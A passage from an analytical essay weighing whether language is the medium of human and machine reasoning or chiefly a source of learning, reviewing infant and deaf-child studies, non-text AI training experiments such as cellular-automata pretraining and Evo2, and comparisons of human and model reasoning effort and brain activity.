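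The infants may also be doing something simpler, since someone who sees one of two objects leave can expect the other to remain without representing "or". Children of two and a half already talk, so any linguistic skill they lack must develop after their first words. The findings are compatible with an early, limited ability that language later extends, but they don't establish it.

Fedorenko and colleagues add that primates, crows, elephants and cephalopods such as octopuses solve problems and draw inferences. Deaf children who grow up with little language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes, though with some delays. These findings rule out the strongest claim about learning a language, that all complex reasoning depends on it. Lupyan and his co-authors don't make that claim. They accept that animals solve problems without language, and limit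 their own claim to more distinctively human abilities, such as analogy and a sophisticated understanding of other minds.

Fedorenko and colleagues also object that the brain's language network is separate from its reasoning systems in children by about age four. This is evidence against the idea that children reason with their language network, but much weaker evidence about where they got their concepts, because one brain system can learn from information that arrives through another.

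### Learning by ear and learning by sight

Kean and colleagues use this distinction to answer the argument from development. They accept that language can help people learn abstract logical and relational ideas. But people also learn concepts by looking at things, and nobody concludes from this that people think with their visual system.

Suppose one person learns how a boiler works by watching the pump start and the pipe warm up, and another learns it from a manual. Later, both feel a cold pipe in the dark and conclude that the boiler is off. Either person might be reasoning with a mental diagram, a set of abstract rules or something else, and we can't tell which just from how they learned about the boiler.

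This is a good reply to anyone who infers the medium claim from studies of homesigners or deaf children. It does not affect the learning claim, and Kean and colleagues say that their experiments do not address how people acquire logical concepts. The comparison with vision illustrates how much a source of learning can matter, because language can replace much of what vision teaches but not all of it. According to Xie and Alanwar, people born blind learn a great deal about the appearance of animals from language, and their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people in most respects but differs on colour.

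The learning claim leaves open how much of what language teaches can be learned from other experience. The homesigners' experience of money and trade taught them only part of what language teaches about exact numbers. There is much less evidence about the logic of "if" and "not". Kean and colleagues say it is an open question whether people need exposure to language to learn to reason logically. Matching poker chips and predicting a mistaken choice don't test whether someone can make a logical inference, such as working out that the boiler is off.

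## What models learn from text and what other data can replace

Researchers can choose everything a model learns from, whereas they can't withhold language from a child to see which inferences she fails to learn. Rothschild argues that AI companies have in effect already run this experiment on models, and that only the systems they trained on language learned to reason about a wide range of subjects. The most obvious possible counterexamples from 2025 and 2026 don't refute this claim. But newer experiments show that models can learn some of the mechanisms of reasoning from data without words, and Rothschild's explanation for the success of text is probably incomplete.

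### Rothschild's argument

Rothschild's first premise is that only AI systems with extensive training on natural language are good at cross-domain reasoning. His standard for "good" is low: a system has to make reasonably good inferences about many subjects, such as causes, numbers and what people want, without merely repeating its training data. For example, he asked ChatGPT what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it.

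Rothschild distinguishes this from mere fluency by imagining a program that, when asked why US states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and vaguely on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. Language models usually answer such questions, so they must have learned more than how to form sentences.

By contrast, programs that recognise faces, drive cars or play Go have narrow skills. A program that plays video games typically needs far more practice at each game than a person does, presumably because people bring general knowledge to a new game. Rothschild's premise is about existing AI. He doesn't claim that reasoning requires language, since animals and infants reason about several domains without it. He says a video predictor trained without any language would refute the premise if its continuations showed good reasoning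 about causes, agents and numbers. So would a program that learned new games as quickly as people do.

The second step is that language makes such a difference because it leaves out so much detail, which gives a model that predicts text far fewer possibilities to consider than one that predicts video. Thirty seconds of video at the quality of a poor video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" needs roughly 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft needs about 12 million, or 60,000 times as many. The video also shows the thief's coat and how the lock was cut, but the owner doesn't need these details to conclude that she will have to walk home. Language can also describe almost anything, unlike chess notation, which is compact but limited to chess. Rothschild thinks this combination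 of compactness and range makes general inference computationally tractable.

In the third step, he suggests that language helps people reason in a similar way. If a compact format makes inference easier for a neural network, it may also do so for a brain, and languages may have evolved partly to be useful for thinking. He concludes that language may not be necessary for any kind of thought, but that it could make some inferences much easier.

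The second step combines two possible benefits of a compact format. The format may provide better material to learn from, which would support only the learning claim, or better representations to reason with, which would support the medium claim.

### Challengers from 2025 and 2026

In his 2024 argument, Rothschild took language models to be weak at logic, mathematics and long arguments. This is no longer true. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score in December 2025 on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high school students. The same model scored below 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders, so its abilities were uneven, but they were far stronger than Rothschild's premise allows.

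In a note added in May 2026, Rothschild says that models trained to write out their reasoning support his conclusions. These models do show how far a system can get by reasoning in text, but developers also trained them with reinforcement learning, so their mathematical skill doesn't come only from imitating human writing.

To refute the other half of the premise, a system would have to reason across domains and have learned without language. Google's video generator Veo 3 comes close to meeting the first condition. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a picture and a written instruction for each of 62 kinds of task, and it generated an eight-second video continuing from the picture. It had some success with tasks involving floating objects, tools, simple puzzles and extending a visual rule. Given ten attempts, it solved 78 per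 cent of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor.

But Veo 3 follows written instructions, so its training must have linked words to video. The service also uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked some other tasks by giving the pictures to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the mazes. The video generator therefore probably solved the mazes itself, using frames as its intermediate steps. This is evidence against the view that a model has to reason in words, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to reason without them.

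Some video models learn without language. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes models such as V-JEPA 2, which learn by predicting missing or future parts of videos. These models can support physical planning, and researchers typically add language only afterwards. Their known reasoning skills are mostly about objects and movement. *UniVR* (2026) presents a system that plans in images "free from dense language supervision", though this wording doesn't rule out some use of language.

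It is also unclear whether language helps a system learn to see. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which visual representations learned without language match those learned with it. But *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports that a network trained to generate video from text outperformed V-JEPA and another video-only method under comparable conditions. The tasks included estimating depth and camera position, so even a clear advantage would be evidence about perception more than reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* notes that large-scale training has been less successful for vision than for language, and that vision models still struggle with general problem-solving.

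Puzzle-solving networks are the clearest examples of reasoning without language. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it starts with a draft answer and a hidden state, updates the hidden state several times, revises the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2, tests in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. These scores were higher than those of most large language models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

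*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that such networks train from scratch on the competition's own tasks, so they learn nothing from text or anything else beyond the puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several of them with an ordinary network on Sudoku, mazes, the Game of Life and ARC. The recursive models were much better at Sudoku and mazes, but the ordinary network was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. No system in the comparison solved more than 12 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 in two attempts.

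In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters trained to predict the next letter of DNA sequences instead of text. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits. One rule flips every digit and then sets the first four to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. They encoded the digits as randomly chosen DNA letters, gave the model up to 128 examples of a rule, and asked it to apply the rule to a new string.

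With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models gave exactly the right string more than 40 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with a similar amount of computation, scored almost 35 per cent on the same problems written in random digits. Both did better than a program that always guessed the most common output. Evo2 was better at operations on the whole string, and Qwen at tasks that required counting digits. The format was deliberately unfamiliar to Qwen, which did far better when the researchers used ordinary 0s and 1s, so these results don't show that DNA is better training data than text.

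These results do show that a network can learn to infer an unfamiliar rule from examples, a general procedure of the kind reasoning needs, without any training on language. But DNA contains no information about boilers, trains or friends, so Evo2 learns nothing about such domains that it could combine. None of these systems meets both of Rothschild's conditions, but together they show that at least some of the abilities he has in mind can be learned without language.

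### Automata, algorithms and proofs before text

Researchers can first train a network on data other than text. They then discard its input and output tables for the old symbols, keep most of its other weights, and train it on text. They compare it with a network that starts on text with random weights. If the first network learns better, it must have carried over something useful other than knowledge of words. Three groups published such experiments in 2026.

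In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026), Lee, Han and colleagues trained language models on patterns that evolve on a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell has one of ten states, and its next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. They generated a new rule for each sequence by choosing random weights for a tiny neural network, so the model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next ones, much as people had to discover the rules behind lists of digits in Kean's experiment.

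In January 2026, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues published *Procedural Pretraining*, in which they first trained networks on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing repeated symbols, or merging two lists. Different algorithms taught different skills. Training small networks on correctly nested brackets raised their accuracy at finding one item in a list of 30 pairs from about 10 to 98 per cent. The benefits disappeared when the researchers scrambled either the order of the symbols in the training sequences or the trained weights within each layer. The improvement therefore depended on structure the networks had learned, not just on starting with weights of a convenient size.

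In *Logic Before Language*, which followed in August, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal derivations as training data. They collected 247 patterns of inference, including modus ponens and modus tollens, chained them into proofs, and trained a model to write the next step. The data contained only logical notation, so it included the inference in the boiler problem but no sentences about boilers.

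The groups measured the benefit in different ways. One common measure is perplexity,

perplexity = e^(average loss per token),

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better. The table gives the main results.

| | Lee and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data before text | 164 million tokens of cellular automata | 2.1 million tokens from simple algorithms | About 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations |
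| Model size | 400 million to 3 billion parameters | Up to 1.3 billion; smaller for the result below | 254 million |
| Text afterwards | Up to 98 billion tokens | 655 million tokens | About 100 billion tokens |
| Result compared with text alone | Perplexity up to 6% lower on educational web text | Same loss with 45% less web text | 87.4% rather than 77.3% on 17 language skills |
| What carried over | Mostly the attention layers | Feed-forward layers for prose, attention layers for code | Network weights as a whole, without a test of separate layers |

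In Lee's most striking comparison, some models began with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, about ten times the amount of automata data that other models began with. After the main training on text, the models that began with web text still had about 5 per cent higher perplexity than those that began with automata. So brief training on unfamiliar rules can teach a model something that a modest amount of extra text does not.

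The effect on reasoning was much smaller. In Lee's 1.6-billion-parameter models, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent with 32 attempts per problem. It rose more on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent with four attempts. A small advantage on a programming test was not statistically significant.

Jiang's saving of 45 per cent is large, but the researchers measured it with far less text than developers normally use. Cheng and colleagues tried training on similar algorithmic data before 100 billion tokens of text. This still gave slightly lower perplexity than text alone, but a slightly worse score of 76.8 per cent on the 17 skills. An early advantage can therefore mostly disappear as a model trains on more text. Formal derivations worked better, giving an average of 80 per cent on those skills with 36 billion fewer tokens of text.

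This result calls for caution too. Cheng and colleagues ran the full training only once for each kind of data. They also counted only tasks on which at least one of the models that began with symbols reached 80 per cent, which may favour those models over the one trained on text alone. The derivations lowered perplexity by only about 1 per cent, from 11.18 to 11.07. Most importantly, the tasks tested skills such as forming words, manipulating strings and reading short passages, not reasoning in natural language. Nobody knows, therefore, whether training on modus tollens in symbols helped the model reason with "if" and "not" in English.

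The three experiments show that models can learn useful parts of reasoning without words. These parts probably include tracking items over a long sequence and inferring a rule from its effects. Where models store them is less clear. Lee found that attention layers mattered most, while Jiang found that feed-forward layers mattered more for ordinary prose. Differences in their training data may explain the disagreement.

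Every model in these experiments went on to train on text, so the results don't show that text is dispensable. In Lee's largest run, the automata made up less than 0.2 per cent of the training data. Lee and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train models mostly on synthetic data and use a small, carefully chosen collection of texts to teach meaning. If such a model reasoned as well as current ones, it would be strong evidence against a broad learning claim. At present, the results fit the narrower claim that a model can learn general procedures from many kinds of data but learns what to apply them to mainly from text.

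### Pictures, video and text in the same model

If text supplies something that other data lacks, adding text should help a model with other tasks more than adding other data helps it with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found this asymmetry. Researchers at Meta trained models from scratch on a fixed 50 billion tokens of visual data and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved every category of visual question answering, from recognising objects to reading charts. It also helped the models predict images that came without any text.

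When the researchers instead fixed the amount of text and added captioned images, scores on language tests fell slightly. Adding training on image generation made little difference to language performance. The benefit of text therefore isn't just an effect of extra training. They attribute the fall mainly to the captions, which are very different from ordinary prose, so it doesn't show that images are useless for learning language.

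The benefit for images without captions has two possible explanations. Text may have taught the model what the world contains, which would support the learning claim, or it may have taught the same general machinery that the automata taught. Jiang and colleagues cite related work in which data from simple algorithms also improves visual learning, even though that data contains no information about the world.

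Hwang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B, which had already learned from text, and trained it on nearly 7 million video clips without captions to predict the next part of each frame. They then gave it the same training on images and text as a model that had not been trained on the clips. The video training raised average scores by 5.1 points on image tests and 2.9 points on video tests. The average text score was 48.9 per cent with the video training and 48.0 per cent without it.

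That small difference is weak evidence that video improves verbal reasoning. Training on images and text made both models worse at school mathematics than the original Qwen, by 18.6 points for the model trained on video and 23.5 for the one that wasn't. Training on video seems to have reduced this loss, perhaps because the model had already adapted to visual input.

### Compression and other explanations for text's success

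Shortness alone can't explain why text works so well. A file-compression program can shorten a text without losing information, but it hides the patterns a model would learn from. Rothschild acknowledges that the number of possible continuations matters less than how predictable they are, and says language is very predictable. Lee and colleagues found that the right degree of regularity depends on the goal. Code benefited more from simple automata, while mathematics and web text benefited more from complex ones.

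The bicycle comparison also omits what the reader has to know. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook, a table of meanings shared by speaker and listener. The message about the theft can be short because its recipient already knows about bicycles, ownership and thieves. An untrained model has to build this codebook from the relations between words in an enormous amount of text. The saving is therefore much less than a factor of 60,000 for a learner that starts from nothing.

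There is still good evidence that compression gives text some advantage. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models from scratch on text and visual data and measured how much of each the models needed as they grew. Vision needed significantly more data than language, as one would expect if images contain more irrelevant detail.

A second explanation is that people select what is worth saying. This differs from compression, although both leave out details. Someone could describe a photograph in English by naming the colour of every dot, but the description would be extremely long and almost useless. Writers normally mention what matters to a reader. They also record causes, reasons and conclusions that a camera can't film, such as why someone thinks the boiler is off. Lee and colleagues call text "a lossy record of human cognition". A model that predicts such a record has to predict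 the results of many inferences that people have already made.

Hwang's experiment provides a small test of this explanation. The researchers had another model write captions for the video, then trained Qwen to predict those captions instead of the next part of the video. Predicting a caption of the next frame worked about as well on visual tests as predicting the video itself, but lowered the average text score by 1.5 points. Predicting a caption of the current frame gave almost the same image scores as no video training. Putting a video's content into words did not by itself make it better training data. The captioning model was told to describe only what was visible, so its text lacked the explanations and arguments that people write. This fits the selection account, but Qwen had already learned from human text, and the benefits Hwang measured were mostly visual.

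Quantity is a weaker explanation. Hwang and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, or 2.6 times the indexed web. Developers don't usually train on all of it, and processing video takes a lot of compute, so we can't tell from the stock alone what an equally large effort on video would produce. DNA is a better comparison. The largest Evo2 model learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, about a quarter as many as Qwen3, but did not become a general reasoner. Current methods may need a large amount of data, but the data also has to be about the right things.

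The hardest alternative to rule out is that models owe much of their reasoning to code and mathematics. Developers include both in the text used to train language models, and Jiang and colleagues describe training on code as an established practice that people think helps with compositional and recursive reasoning. Since people understand code mainly outside the brain's language network, crediting language with everything a model learns from code would be misleading. A formula or program is even more compact than a sentence about the same calculation, and it shows exactly what follows from what.

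The Qwen results suggest that different kinds of training data support different abilities. After training on images and text, the model lost much of its skill at mathematics and multi-step problems, while its general knowledge and common sense hardly changed. But this shows only which skills further training can damage. The model might have learned mathematics from prose, formulas or code. To find out, researchers would have to train matched models with and without each of these.

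These explanations have different consequences for the hypothesis. If compression or human selection is responsible, language itself is a major cause, because it lets people leave out what doesn't matter and state what they have concluded. If the main causes are quantity or code, comparing language models with other systems gives much weaker evidence about language. Selection currently seems the most promising explanation for reasoning about everyday subjects, and compression probably lets models learn from so many selected cases. For mathematics and logic, formal symbols may matter at least as much.

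### From models to people

Even if Rothschild is right about models, people learn under very different conditions. Xie and Alanwar give an estimate that a person takes in 30 to 400 million words by age 20, a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth of what a large language model is trained on. But people receive much more information through their senses than through language. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the eyes send the brain roughly 10 million.

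These figures can support either side. Someone who hears so few words could benefit especially if those words are compact and well chosen. But she also has a huge supply of other data, and with whatever evolution has built into her brain, she may not need language to make sense of that data. Rothschild accepts that people probably learn much about objects, agents and causes without words.

Tenenbaum emphasizes this second point. Mice build models of their surroundings and use them in new situations, with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours and without learning from text. He concludes that intelligence begins with a capacity to model the world and choose actions, and that language later extends this capacity. This is a good objection to the idea that inference from raw experience is intractable without language. It may be intractable only for a network that starts with very little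 structure.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues are building systems on this principle. A language model translates sentences into a small program that represents possible situations, and the program calculates what is probably true. Such a system still contains a language model, so it wouldn't refute Rothschild's premise about AI. But if it worked across many domains, it would show that language can bring information into a reasoning system without being the format the system reasons in.

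## Similarities between human and model reasoning

People and language models learn under very different conditions, but they spend longer on many of the same problems and accept some of the same bad arguments. Researchers can also use a model's hidden states to predict activity in the brain of someone reading the same text. Most of the similarities found so far have a simpler explanation than that both reason in language. The problem may be hard for anyone, the model may have learned from human writing, or both may be responding to the same task.

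### Barenholtz's theory

Language models generate text by autoregression, choosing each token based on everything before it. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz thinks that human language works this way too. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), he imagines archaeologists who find tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that can predict the right side of each tablet from the left. A language model is like this algorithm. It represents "red" only by its relations to words such as "orange", "blood" and "stop", yet it writes fluently. Barenholtz concludes that language contains enough structure to generate the next word without reference to the world, and that the brain may generate words from the same structure. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026), which compares his theory with that of the linguist Roy Harris, stresses that he doesn't claim the brain literally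 is a language model.

He also extends the idea well beyond language. In a conversation transcribed as Thoughtforms Life's *discussion 1 with elan barenholtz*, he describes realising that language needs no model of the world to continue. In a 2025 talk, summarised in MPCR Lab's *Barenholtz at Wolfram Institute*, he proposed autoregression as a fundamental principle of language, cognition and many natural systems. In this version, each step depends on the earlier history as well as the current state.

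His main evidence is that language models work at all. The abstract of the keynote lecture *LLMs and the Brain* adds parallels between the models and the brain. Neural activity fades gradually, so earlier input can still affect what comes next, and loops in the cortex feed signals back. Recent experience also affects people, and something they have encountered before can influence their responses even if they don't remember it.

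The success of language models shows that text can be predicted from earlier text, but not that people produce it by the same method. A program could learn to predict sea level from old tide tables without representing the Moon, and its success would not be evidence about what causes tides. Phillip Hart, a reader who replied to Barenholtz's essay, argues that text has structure because human brains created it, and that children learn words partly by noticing what their caregivers refer to. The parallels with the brain are too general to be strong evidence of a shared method, because animals without language also have fading neural activity and feedback loops.

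The theory that thought is autoregressive doesn't settle whether language is its medium. If every step had to be a word, S.A. and G.S. should not have been able to find the rules behind lists of digits. If a step can also be an image, a movement or an abstract state, the theory describes how one thought leads to the next but doesn't specify their format. Coconut's continuous thoughts, for example, are autoregressive but aren't words.

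### Response times and reasoning tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the effort that people and models spend on the same problems. They timed people's answers and counted the tokens in the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model that learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), Hu and Wang adapted six of that study's seven tasks and gave figures for the human data.

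| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in numerals and in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Inferring a relation from other relations | 84 | 310 |
| Judging causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

The seventh task consisted of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Within a task, the correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens the model used averaged 0.57, so each accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

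A correlation of this size doesn't require any shared way of thinking. Suppose that a problem's difficulty, D, affects both human response times, H, and the number of tokens, T, and that nothing else affects both. If the relationships are linear, then

r(H, T) = r(H, D) × r(T, D).

If difficulty correlates at 0.8 with response times and at 0.7 with token counts, difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.56 between response times and token counts, almost exactly the average that de Varda and colleagues found. Averaging over all the problems in a task removes much of the remaining variation, so we should expect a higher correlation between tasks. Difficulty may just be the number of steps a problem takes. A program with no language that adds numbers column by column also takes more steps for longer numbers, as people do.

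De Varda doesn't think the result shows a common medium either. He told the McGovern Institute that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation is probably abstract and non-linguistic. The errors are good evidence that the text is an unreliable record of the computation, but they don't show what format the hidden states have.

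Critics questioned whether tokens measure effort at all. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that a correlation cannot show that the tokens help the model solve the problem. They changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long solutions to problems as easy as 2 + 2. Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that similar performance need not come from similar mechanisms. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is about how effort should vary with a problem's demands, not that people and models follow the same steps. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves out the part of the comparison that could have supported a common basis in language.

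Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The match with human response times was almost the same at every setting, but this is less informative than it seems because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic. Their comparisons between easy and hard sums are more informative. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit significantly slowed people down when the sums were in numerals (p = 0.007) but not in words (p = 0.26), and the larger model showed the same pattern. The match is interesting, but a significant result and a non-significant one don't establish that the effect of carrying differs between the two formats.

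The average correlations also hide a difference between people and models. Han-Yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared wrong and right answers to the same problem. Models spent more effort on wrong answers than on right ones, while people spent less. People seem to give up on problems they can't solve, while models keep writing. Both still spend more effort on hard problems overall, so a correlation across problems makes them look alike.

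Another result suggests that the similarity comes from how developers train reasoning models, and that a shared language is not enough. Developers often make a cheaper model by training it to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Hu and Wang report earlier work in which the average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the original models, which were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 0.34 for their imitators. The imitators had also learned from text and wrote long chains of thought, but they had not practiced finding correct answers for themselves. That practice may be what teaches a model to match its effort to the problem.

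### Choosing the best explanation

Someone who has learned which types of syllogism are hard might spend longer on them without thinking any harder. To avoid this problem, Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation, where the form of a problem doesn't reveal how hard it is. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "They had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone had rung during a performance. (The intended answer is the phone.)

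Arthur tested 120 native English speakers on 160 such items, with each person answering 40, and gave all 160 to eight models. Longer items take longer to read, and length alone correlated with response time at 0.67, so Arthur used partial correlations to control for length. For the seven reasoning models, the partial correlation between response time and token count ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33, and all seven were significant. Some of the variation in people's response times is unpredictable, but GPT-OSS-120B accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

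Larger models did not match people better. GPT-OSS-20B came second, at 0.41, ahead of models many times its size. DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained to reason but was told to think step by step, had the lowest correlation, at 0.20. Its correlation did not differ significantly from DeepSeek-R1's (p = 0.22), so this experiment provides little support for the idea that reinforcement learning makes models' effort human-like. Single runs are also noisy. When Arthur let GPT-OSS-20B choose its tokens with some randomness and averaged 25 runs, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

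People and models also failed on the same items. People were right 79 per cent of the time overall, but only 49 per cent on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, which is no better than guessing between two options. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning and had not memorised the answers.

Some of the agreement probably comes from the way the items were made. Volunteers wrote an explanation for each story, and others altered it slightly to make a wrong one. The makers of the dataset then used a language model to select the pairs hardest to tell apart, so some of the "wrong" explanations may be nearly as good as the right ones. Almost any system that compares two options will take longer and make more errors when they are close, whether or not it compares them in words. Using abduction rules out one shortcut, but not this effect of the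 task's structure.

### Believable conclusions

The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but it is invalid, as replacing "roses" with "cows" shows. People are more likely to accept the version about roses, even though both have the same form. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and others reported a similar tendency in models. Arthur suggests that this shared tendency may help explain why people and models find the same items difficult.

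Language models could have learned to accept bad arguments for true conclusions by imitation, since their training text includes many such arguments. The habit could also be sensible for any learner, because true conclusions are more often worth accepting than false ones and checking an argument's form takes effort. A reasoner that knows a lot about roses would benefit from this habit whether it represented roses in words, pictures or something else. If anything, these content effects count against the simplest version of the claim that language is the medium of reasoning, because an operation that works only on "all", "so" and the positions of the nouns should treat roses and cows alike. A supporter of the claim could reply that the meanings of the nouns also influence the inference, but that would give grammar a smaller role.

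*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that people and models share mechanisms for everyday reasoning. It notes that models can give plausible causal explanations without ever having intervened in the world, although some researchers had considered intervention essential for learning about causes. This suggests that people may rely on learned patterns more than they realise, though those patterns need not come from language.

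People and models also have different biases. Suppose that a pipe gets warm if the boiler is running or the sun is shining, and that each of these has an independent probability of one half. When the pipe is warm, the probability that the boiler is running is

0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

If we then learn that the sun is shining, the probability should fall back to 0.5, because the sun already explains the warmth. People typically lower their estimate too little, and they tend to treat independent causes as related. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports that most models don't show these biases and follow the stated rules more strictly, whereas people seem to allow for causes that the problem doesn't mention. Learning from human text therefore doesn't give a model every human reasoning habit. This may be because people seldom write down the probabilities that would reveal the bias, or because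 later training removes it.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Comparisons with the brain might seem more direct, since they concern representations and not just behaviour. The usual method is an encoding model. Volunteers read or listen to text in a scanner, and researchers run the same text through a language model. For each voxel, they look for a set of weights that turns the model's hidden states into a prediction of the brain's response. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, choose the weights w that minimise

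|y − Xw|² + α|w|²,

where y contains the brain responses and each row of X contains the model's features for one stimulus. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises large weights, so that the fit doesn't just memorise noise. The researchers fit the weights on 80 per cent of the data and predict the other 20 per cent. They then correlate the predictions with the real responses, and repeat this until every part of the data has served as the test.

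Like a probe, an encoding model shows that information is present, but not that the brain and the language model use it in the same way. If a brain area responds more to food than to furniture, any model that distinguishes the two topics can predict some of that area's activity. The brain area might represent a food by its taste, while the model represents it by the words that tend to appear near its name.

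Much of this work concerns the language network, where a good match between model and brain is weak evidence about reasoning. According to Arthur, Badr AlKhamissi and others tracked this match during models' training in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). They found that it correlated mainly with knowledge of formal linguistic rules, and less with world knowledge and reasoning. We would expect this if the language network processes grammar and does little of the reasoning, as Kean's scans suggest. A model could become much better at logic without resembling that network more closely.

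Ryskina and colleagues studied brain areas beyond the language network, using scans of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts. Each concept appeared in sentences, in clouds of related words and with pictures. Fifteen language models predicted activity better in areas that responded to a concept similarly across all three formats, including areas that respond only weakly to language. This suggests that models represent some of the same distinctions of meaning that the brain makes outside its language network. But each picture appeared with the written word for the concept, so reading that word could account for some of the consistency.

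### Specialised models and specialised brain areas

If brains and models both divide their work between systems, as the ablation experiments suggest, a model that specialises in numbers might best match the brain's number areas. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They made six "experts" from each of three language models, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, both by instructing the model to focus on the domain and by training it further on suitable text. They then used encoding models to predict the brain activity of 62 people in three existing datasets. Three people had listened to stories, 49 to *The Little Prince*, and ten had read short passages.

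For each brain region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity inside the region compared with outside it. An expert with no special relation to its region would have an average rank of 3.5. The main measure, displacement, is

3.5 − average rank of the matching experts,

so a positive number means that matching experts did better than chance. (The reading data had only five regions, which makes the chance rank 3.) The table gives the results for all 62 people. Its last column shows how much higher the matching expert's correlation with brain activity was than that of the other experts.

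| Model and method | Displacement | P-value | Advantage in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction | 0.49 | below 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| Llama, further training | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen, instruction | 0.17 | 0.051 | 0.0007 |
| Qwen, further training | 0.37 | 0.033 | 0.0008 |
| Phi-4, instruction | 0.26 | 0.058 | 0.0007 |
| Phi-4, further training | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.0008 |

Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The best result was for the instructed Llama experts on data from the three people who listened to stories, where every matching expert ranked first or second in its region. In one control, training models on pirate English and other odd styles changed them almost four times as much but did not produce the same match. In another, giving a model only a domain's vocabulary usually worked less well than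 telling it to act as an expert, though not for Qwen on the two story datasets.

The effect is consistent, but an advantage of 0.001 in a correlation has little practical meaning, and specialising Llama barely changed its accuracy over the whole brain. The spatial experts matched their region when the researchers used instructions but matched it only at chance level after further training, and nobody knows why. For the two story datasets, Sourati and colleagues also took the regions from a database of published studies instead of locating them in each person.

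Sourati and colleagues suggest that models trained only on text may already represent content that the brain processes outside its language network, and that specialising the models makes that content more apparent. This would modestly support the learning claim in models, but it provides little evidence about where people's brain areas got their information.

### Reading about reasoning

Participants in these three datasets listened or read but didn't have to solve problems. A match between the reasoning expert and the brain's reasoning areas may therefore mean only that both respond to passages in which someone plans or works something out. A listener can follow the sentence "She realised that the boiler must be off" without making the inference herself. The stimulus was also language in every case, which makes it hard to tell whether people reason in language or only received the input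 that way. The effort experiments have the same limitation, because most of the problems were given to both people and models as text.

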